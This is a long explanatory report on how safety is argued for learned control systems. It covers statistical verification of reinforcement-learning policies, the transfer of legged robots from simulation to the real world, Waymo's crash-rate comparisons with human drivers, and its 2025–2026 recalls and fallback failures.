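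The final claim is that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of runs from the region would fail. By the formula for failure-free miles, supporting this claim would take 459 runs without a failure. But the actual procedure requires well over 1,000 clean runs in a row, according to *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), the paper that introduced this way of combining training and testing.

The verified regions were 6.14 times as large as the certified ones for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these factors compare volumes, which the method tries to maximise, both correspond to axes about 57% longer on average, because the cart-pole's region has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve. The guarantee for the certified regions covers every starting state, but only in the linear model, while the guarantee for the verified regions uses a fuller simulation but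 allows one run in a hundred to fail.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse in the same test, even though its training had converged:

| Training method | Cart-pole, certified region | Cart-pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, certified region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with statistical verification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
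| Reinforcement learning with safety constraints | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| Learned correction added to the linear controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

The figures are the estimated shares of runs that broke a safety limit. Published walking policies have the same problem. *SMC-ES* tested 25 of them on four simulated legged robots, and 19 failed. The paper's own method produced a policy that passed on a simulated humanoid, with falling counted as a violation.

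For the drone in the PID example, the stability margin is how much longer the real delay can be than the modelled one before the drone becomes unstable, though it holds only for small movements around one operating point. Statistical verification covers large movements, motors at their limits and networks of any design. However, its 99% confidence does not apply if the real delay is longer than any in the simulation, and the result does not show how much extra delay would cause a failure.

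The permitted failure rate of 1% is also high for a machine that could hurt someone. Lowering it to one in a million at the same confidence would take about 4.6 million runs without a failure. A fast simulator can do that many, but by then errors in the simulator may matter more than the number of runs.

### From simulated coverage to real ground

The verified policies of Curcio and colleagues did well on hardware. With a powerful fan blowing at the quadrotor, both learned policies completed the course, while the mathematically certified linear controller failed. They conclude that the size of a policy's verified region indicates, before deployment, how well the policy will work. As evidence, they report that quadrotor policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the test only in the small initial region, could not complete a course in a more detailed simulator. That course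 may have taken the drone outside the small region, but the change of simulator could also explain the failures.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), counts against the conclusion. It compared plain networks with networks that add a correction to a linear controller. At 50 commands a second, the combined quadrotor policies had larger verified regions on average and did better in the detailed simulator. On the real quadrotor, the combined policy crashed at both 50 and 100 commands a second, while the plain network completed the course. Cao and colleagues blame the linear part, which relied on an inaccurate model of the drone. They acknowledge that the guarantees hold in reality only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

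Results with ANYmal give mixed support to the idea that coverage in simulation carries over to the real world. The best evidence for it is the policy that crossed mud and snow after training on rigid ground, and Lee and colleagues argue that engineers may not need to simulate the full variety of the physical world. But the same robot could not take a step when the motor model was wrong. Miki and colleagues found that when the simulated stairs had slightly sloping risers, the policy relied on the slope and transferred poorly, so they rebuilt the stairs from boxes. In *ROOF*, the real G1 got out from under movable objects less reliably than it had in simulation.

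One possible explanation for these cases is that mud and snow disturb the legs much as the slips, pushes and trips in training do, so a policy that responds to joint measurements can cope. A wrong motor delay in the simulator, however, affects every movement, and a policy trained with it doesn't learn to correct for the error. If this is right, developers would need to check the simulator against the real machine as carefully as they check the policy against the simulator. Curcio and colleagues' hardware results come from a cart on a rail and a drone in an indoor cage, and they leave four-legged and humanoid robots to future work.

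## Waymo's crash record: safety argued from miles driven

Waymo has far more evidence from real use than the walking-robot teams, which had a few hours or kilometres of outdoor trials. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company uses the crash record from those miles to argue that its cars are safer than human drivers. Before each software release, it separately argues that the new version is ready for the road.

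### Learned models in the car and the simulator

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model from which engineers derive the driving software. Its first part combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and their properties, along with numerical summaries for later stages. A second part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, works more slowly and interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this part can signal that the car should turn around, even if the lanes are physically clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. The full model is too big to run on board, so engineers train a smaller "student" model to reproduce its behaviour.

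A separate validation layer in the car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This resembles runtime assurance, which depends on a verified monitor. However, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as "AI-based" and gives no proof that it works.

The same large model also underlies Waymo's simulator and its Critic, a program that flags poor driving on the road and in simulation. The simulator is closed-loop, so the surrounding traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves, unlike in a replay of recorded traffic. In February 2026, Waymo announced a version of the simulator that generates artificial camera and lidar images. The company writes that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because a gap in the shared model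 could affect the driving software, the simulator and the Critic together, so tests on closed courses and public roads are still necessary.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's standard for release is "absence of unreasonable risk". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria the company uses to judge it. For collision avoidance, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start and compare the software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. For predicted collision risk, they combine real and simulated collisions into an expected rate per million miles at each severity level, then compare it with a rate for human drivers. Other criteria cover traffic law, pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

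The owner of each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The Board decides whether and how to release the software. It can release it in stages, exclude conditions such as dense fog, and cap the fleet's mileage in each city. A cap limits the harm if the software crashes more often than predicted.

Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, do not publish the numerical targets, and the Board weighs the criteria together without giving any one priority. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo measures but not what result would stop a release. The researchers do say that single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

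*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Waymo's safety case, which documents this process and tests whether it is credible. A team separate from the people who run the process writes the safety case. In November 2025, Waymo announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. According to EVMagz, the auditors found that the safety framework complied with an industry best practice for assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance arguments. Such an audit supports the claim that Waymo follows a sound process, but it is much weaker evidence about the failure rate of any particular release.

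### The figures of September 2026

For evidence about failure rates, Waymo relies on crashes after release. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences on Waymo's Safety Impact page:

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
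|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The comparison includes crashes in which something touched a Waymo car that was moving or stopped in the road, regardless of fault, but excludes properly parked cars. The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Waymo has less control over these because its car is often the one in front.

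### Building the human benchmark

The expected crash numbers come from state police records and official estimates of how far people drive. Waymo uses data from the counties it serves, including only passenger cars and similar vehicles and leaving out freeways.

The comparison with human drivers counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, but dividing their one crash by their combined miles would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

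Many drivers never report their crashes. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one. Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for all injuries. Without it, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

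The last adjustment is for place. Waymo's cars spend more time than the average driver in dense districts, where crashes are more common. Waymo therefore divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each one by its own driving there:

benchmark = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in cell i, and hᵢ is the human crash rate in that cell.

The choice of area can greatly affect the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calculated a human rate of 1.27, using police records without correcting for unreported crashes. The two rates differ by a factor of more than five, and that correction would account for a factor of 1.47. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland.

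Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because official mileage data don't include it. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo drives about four times as large a share of its miles at night as the average driver does. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the lack of adjustment probably makes Waymo's results look worse than they should.

### One comparison worked through

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, is the best independent check on Waymo's method. Companies that operate automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA. Until June 2025, they had to report even scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. The researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents from several companies and excluded those that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. For the rest, they judged whether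 a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept the doubtful cases, which raises the robotaxis' crash count.

This left 64 crashes in 49.957 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crashes in 221,992 million miles. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had:

(901,525 / 221,992) × 49.957 ≈ 203 crashes

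The ratio 64/203 is 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The confidence interval shows how much of this difference could be luck. Waymo calculates intervals for its crash rates with the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent random events and finds the range of long-run averages that could plausibly produce the observed count. For 64 crashes, that range is 49.3 to 81.7. A true average below 49.3 would produce 64 or more crashes less than 2.5% of the time, and one above 81.7 would produce 64 or fewer just as rarely. Dividing both limits by 203 gives ratios of 0.24 and 0.40, a reduction of between 60% and 76%. Teoh and colleagues published a nearly identical interval, 60% to 75%.

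For percentage reductions, Waymo uses a related method that also allows for chance in the human count. If its true crash rate is r times the human one, its share p of all the crashes in the two groups should be:

p = rm / (rm + M)

where m is Waymo's mileage and M is the human mileage. An exact binomial interval for p then gives one for r. With so many human crashes, the result is nearly the same, because almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small count.

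### Outcomes the miles can support

The claimed 95% reduction is based on three crashes where 58 were expected. The exact Poisson limits for a count of three are 0.62 and 8.77, which put the reduction between 85% and 99%. That is strong evidence of a large improvement, but 95% is only a rough estimate. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and lists the status as unknown if it can't get one in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

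Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo has driven enough miles in Atlanta to compare injuries of any kind, because the expected number for human drivers is about 56.

Waymo's mileage is still too low to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it cannot yet get a statistically significant result for deaths, so it counts them with serious injuries and does not report them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. At the same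 human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected in 271 million miles, so only a count of zero or one would be significantly lower.

Simulation offers some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of the reconstructions.

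### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably object that Waymo chose its own benchmarks. The company replies that it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can repeat the analysis from its crash reports and downloadable data. The IIHS result supports Waymo's, although Teoh and colleagues had to use the company's mileage figures because the law does not require companies to report mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for those figures by comparing the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but the method cannot measure how often the cars crash.

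Even a fair comparison with the average human driver may set a low bar, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo compares its software with an attentive driver in simulation, but says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, used a somewhat harder benchmark, drivers of recent car models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

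Empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied, have fallen by about as much as injuries.

Another objection is that the software keeps changing, so a multi-year total may not describe the current version. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the data by release would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. The second point weakens as the fleet grows. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over that distance. That is enough to test that quarter separately, at least for injuries, and Waymo acknowledges that more mileage will allow it to examine shorter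 periods.

Expansion to new places creates a similar problem. The figures cover five urban areas without much snow, and exclude freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Waymo argues that each good result also increases confidence in its process for approving new places. This is reasonable for a city much like the first five, but the crash record contains little evidence about icy roads or collisions at freeway speed. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

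Waymo's cars can also request help from human staff in unusual situations. The company says this remote assistance has always been part of the design and that the outside audit found it consistent with industry practice. But the crash rate reflects the cars and staff working together, so it does not show how safe the software would be if staff were slow to answer or the connection failed.

A robotaxi can also cause harm without a crash. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo replies that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped robotaxi. The figures do not include cases where a robotaxi delays an ambulance without touching it. Waymo also excludes crashes to which its car may have contributed without contact, because police data also leave out vehicles that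 were not touched. Its release criteria set limits on improper stops and delays to other traffic, but the Safety Impact page gives no rates for them.

### Low averages and specific defects

A fleet's average crash rate combines its rates in many different situations:

R = Σ sⱼrⱼ

Here sⱼ is the share of miles driven in situation j, and rⱼ is the crash rate in that situation. If a situation is rare enough, its crash rate can be very high without much effect on R.

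Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a particular hazard, and that a defect raises the cars' injury-crash rate on those miles to 100 times the human average, or 377 per million miles. The fleet would have driven about 27,000 of its 271 million miles in that situation, and the defect would have caused about ten injury crashes. Adding them to Waymo's 183 would lower the overall reduction from 82% to 81%. An analyst who counted those miles separately would find ten injury crashes where about 0.1 would be expected at the average human rate.

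Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, is quoted in Smart Cities Dive saying that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. This is right for the average risk, because one incident is almost no evidence of a rate. But one incident can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares and that will recur wherever the same conditions do. Favarò and colleagues accept that a developer needs both kinds of evidence, and call the choice between them a false one.

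Some serious defects would not appear in crash statistics. If a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus and no child is crossing, the crash count stays the same. Waymo has recalled its software over such behaviour while its average crash rate remained far below that of human drivers.

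## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: school buses, floods and closed lanes

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo reported at least five safety defects in its driving system to NHTSA. Under American law, each report starts a recall, but the cars do not have to go to a workshop. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it updates their software or changes the conditions in which they may drive. Waymo listed no collisions in the school-bus and closed-lane reports.

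| Defect | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a stopped school bus (25E084) | December 10, 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, completed November 17, 2025 |
| Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane (26E026) | May 6, 2026 | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| Entering freeway construction zones (26E035) | June 17, 2026 | 3,871 | Software update, completed June 29, 2026 |
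| Entering closed freeway lanes (26E086) | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Interim ban on freeway driving |
| Moving off too early under police direction | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, completed November 6, 2026 |

The vehicle counts differ partly because the fleet grew and partly because each recall covers different cars. The school-bus recall covers only cars that ran the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system with software from an eleven-week period, while the flood recall also includes the sixth generation. Press counts are less dependable. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) mentions a report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, which is the number in the June filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 and quotes details from the new recall documents.

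### School buses and a regression between releases

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car yielding to a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The software then moved the car forward to clear the way, although the bus was loading children.

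The features for priority vehicles predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that a change made the system worse at something it used to do correctly. The new prediction method may have been more accurate on average than the old one, but the fault appeared where its output fed into another part of the software, so a test of prediction accuracy alone could have missed it.

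Waymo does not say in the filing whether the new method is a neural network, so the recall is not evidence that a network failed. Regressions occur in conventional software too. Developers working under DO-178C can use the links between requirements, code and tests to identify what to retest after a change. A learned component lacks such links, so it is harder to identify what to retest.

The first known incident came on September 22, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo's own monitoring detected the event, which did not lead to a citation. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars were passing school buses and found the cause. On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, a software change outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages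 between November 5 and 17.

With the hotfix, the software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus with active signals. This is probably a more reliable fix than correcting the predictions, because a wrong prediction should no longer be enough to set the car moving. Waymo writes that it deployed the hotfix after "successful validation", but gives no test scenarios, number of runs or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the company tested it.

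Waymo's Safety Board decided on December 2 to issue a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company knew of 12 citations related to the defect, all from September 25 to November 14. It acknowledged that driving past a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision, but pointed out that the sensors and the functions for avoiding people had kept working.

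A bus can hide a child until the last moment, so that point is fair for a child in plain view but not for a hidden one. The Robot Report describes a letter from the Austin Independent School District in Texas, which had recorded 19 incidents. In one, a robotaxi passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

### School-bus incidents after the fix

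NHTSA had begun investigating on October 17, 2025. It did so because of a media report about a single incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

Five of the 19 incidents in the Austin district's letter happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had issued updates to solve the problem. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 incidents, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the morning and afternoon school runs.

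One of the January incidents did not follow the sequence described in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was facing it across an undivided road in Austin. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there were no crashes.

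The hotfix dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking someone. This car moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer, so even a flawless hotfix might not have prevented the violation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. But the incident shows why engineers have to test a repair on the whole service, including the staff, as well as on the software they changed.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

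*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) describes the 2,895 vehicles as almost three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns. That fits a fleet of 3,871, the June count, but 2,895 is only about 65% of the 4,488 vehicles in the November recalls.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the two periods differ in length. Many vehicles had the defect for about two months before Waymo finished the hotfix, and nearly a year passed between the hotfix and the query. Suppose there were nine incidents in the two months before and eleven in the ten months after. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by three-quarters. The real numbers may be quite different. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted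 Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so the public can't calculate the two rates.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in the recall report came in about seven weeks. At that rate, ten weeks of school would bring about 17, and if citations arrive independently, the chance of receiving none would be less than one in ten million. Something must have changed, but it may have been how often the cars met school buses or how readily officials issued citations, rather than how the cars behaved. If Waymo solved the problem with later updates, its clean record is evidence that the current software works, but little evidence that the remedy of November 2025 did.

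### Flooded roads

The flood recall began with an incident on April 20, 2026, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove into the flooded section, which was impassable. Waymo identifies the defect as slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads, and the danger as loss of control.

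The software detected the floodwater but responded badly, so a test that scored only detection would have counted this event as a success. Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain hazards, such as a pedestrian who may step off the kerb, because it gives the car more time to stop. It helps much less with deep water, since a slow car that keeps going still ends up in it. But most puddles are harmless, and a car that stops for every one may be hit from behind on a fast road. The software has to judge depth well enough to choose between slowing and stopping, or stop when it is unsure of the depth.

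Waymo acted on the day of the incident, without waiting for such a change. It used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where they were more likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This narrowed the operational design domain, which the company could do within hours because the cars did not have to learn or demonstrate any new behaviour.

The restriction protects cars only from floods that Waymo predicts. If a water main bursts on a dry day, a car can still come across deep water, and its software may respond as it did in April. NHTSA did not accept the restriction as a complete remedy. Its letter acknowledging the recall lists the remedy as not supplied and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing one.

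The flood defect does not appear to be a regression. The flood recall covers driving systems dating back to March 17, 2022, whereas the school-bus recall starts with a single release in August 2025. Checking for regressions by comparing each new release with the previous one cannot reveal a weakness that both versions share.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also goes back to March 2022 and covers fifth-generation cars that can use freeways without a driver. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo had tested on Californian freeways for years but began offering public rides on them only in November 2025. The cars then encountered more roadworks because they drove on freeways more.

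The first events in the filing took place in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19. The cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking an adjacent closed lane and entered freeway lanes under construction. A passenger quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

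Waymo says the May events may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A recognition failure can show up in tests on recorded images of cones and signs, but a priority failure may not, because the software can identify the cones correctly and still steer between them to avoid another hazard. To find a priority failure, engineers have to test both hazards at once, which is the problem of corner cases.

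The school-bus defect also involved two reasonable aims, keeping out of a bus's way and stopping for its signals. A car can satisfy both on almost every trip, so engineers can tell whether the software ranks them correctly only from the rare cases where they conflict. Changing the ranking can also create new problems. A car that now gives more weight to cones than to other hazards might brake harder for debris in its own lane, where the old software would have swerved. Engineers therefore need to test a new ranking both in the situations that led to the recall and in those the old ranking handled well.

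Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down whenever the software detects that the car may be in one, which limits the harm if the other two measures fail. The company also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones and its identification of planned closures. It added more ways for remote assistance to help a car that had entered one, although remote assistance can also be wrong, as it was in the January school-bus incident.

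Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started a gradual return to freeway driving on June 25 and finished the update on June 29. On July 29, Holt (2026) reported the restart in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Barmann wrote a day later that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days.

### Closed lanes and hand signals in autumn 2026

Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes after the June update. Rivers, citing the recall documents, reports that the cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9. In the November 9 incidents, the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

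The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco, using patrol cars to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. No cones or signs mark a rolling closure like this, so drivers have to infer from the patrol cars' movement that they may not pass.

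The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV said these entries came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the events of May 18. It will keep the order in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

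Nobody had been hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo's published crash comparison excludes freeways. The DMV acted because the incursions kept happening. Although eleven incursions without a collision are weak evidence about the average risk, they strongly indicated that the cars still had a fault Waymo had already tried to repair. Each recurrence could also put a fast-moving car among people who were relying on the cones for protection.

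By November 17, Waymo had paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Paoletto adds that Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

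Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on the remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways until it was ready. Rivers's article of November 30 does not report a final fix.

The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. According to Rivers, the defect was that cars failed to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had completed a software update by November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

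The car at the intersection and the cars at the school buses stopped correctly but started moving again too early. A requirement to stop therefore has to include the condition that ends the stop. For a school bus, the lights must go off and the arm must fold in, which a car can check as long as the bus is in view. An officer's signal is harder to handle because it still applies when a passing truck hides the officer. Software that responds only to what its sensors currently detect would treat the signal as gone.

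### Monitoring the fleet as a form of testing

Waymo found the school-bus defect by monitoring its cars in service. Field monitoring can reveal situations that engineers did not think to include in simulation. The process was fairly quick in this case. Waymo itself detected the first known incident, traced the cause in October and completed the hotfix eight weeks after the incident.

But monitoring finds a fault only after the public has been exposed to it. Companies can limit this exposure by releasing software to a few cars first. Nearly four weeks passed between the August release and its wide deployment, but the first known incident came after the wide deployment. A small number of cars will encounter few stopped school buses, so a staged release is much better at exposing common faults than rare ones.

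Monitoring also depends on a company knowing which events to count. Outsiders supplied some of the most important evidence of the failures around school buses. A video from Atlanta led to NHTSA's first investigation, and Austin's buses carry cameras that record every vehicle passing an extended stop arm. Construction sites and flooded roads have no comparable system, so the public record of failures there depends more on Waymo, the police and passengers with phones.

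### How much driving it takes to show that a fix works

Engineers who know the cause of a failure can show that they have repaired that case by recreating the incident and checking that the new software behaves correctly. Showing that similar failures have become rare requires statistical evidence, and the formula for failure-free miles indicates roughly how much driving is needed. For 95% confidence that a fix has reduced the failure rate at all, the updated cars must drive without a similar failure for a distance in which the old software would have failed about three times. For 95% confidence in a tenfold reduction, they must do so for a distance in which the old software would have failed about 30 times.

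The construction-zone filing lists 13 incursions in the spring of 2026, all on three days within just over five weeks. Cars that share software do not fail independently, so it is safer to count days with incursions than individual incursions. At that rate, Waymo would need about five weeks of freeway driving without an incursion to show any improvement, and about a year to show a tenfold improvement. These figures are rough because three days is a small sample and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period.

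Waymo began resuming freeway driving nine days after it started installing the June update. It could not have gathered this much evidence on the road by then, so its confidence must have come mainly from simulation, closed-course driving and other tests. That is a normal way to approve a release, but the filing includes none of the results.

The first closed-lane incidents that Rivers lists came in October, at least three months after the update. Even if the cars had no such incidents in between, and drove as much on freeways as they had in the spring, that record would have supported only the claim that the rate had fallen by more than half, so a partial repair can look complete for three months.

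While Waymo's cars stay off freeways, they cannot enter closed freeway lanes, so the company avoids the calculation. Waymo will face the calculation again when it asks the DMV to lift the order. The DMV has not published how many miles, simulated closures or supervised tests it would accept as evidence that the next fix works.

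## When the fallback fails: the Cruise crash and the San Francisco blackout

Unlike the X-62A, an empty robotaxi has no safety pilot, so its fallback depends on its own software and on staff in another city. That fallback failed in opposite ways in two San Francisco incidents. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. In December 2025, a power cut left Waymo cars stopped in the streets, many waiting for permission to move.

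### Four steps of recovery

To recover from an error, a system has to notice that something is wrong, judge what it is, act, and decide when to resume. Suppose a plastic bag blows over a car's front camera. The software has to notice that the image has gone dark and judge whether the lens is blocked or the car has entered a tunnel. It may then slow down and pull over using the remaining sensors. If the bag blows away, the software has to decide how long the image must stay normal before the car drives on. A mistake at any step can lead to mistakes in the later ones. For example, if the software mistakes the bag for a tunnel, the car will switch on its headlights instead of pulling over.

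A driverless car's fallback usually ends in a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name overstates how safe this condition must be. SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. A car parked in a lay-by meets the definition, and so does one stopped in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on.

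Cruise's software chose between such stops according to how much of the car still worked. If a fault threatened the car's ability to drive, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If it lost all of the main system, it stopped quickly in its lane. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but requires it to keep driving when it may be damaged or perceiving its surroundings incorrectly.

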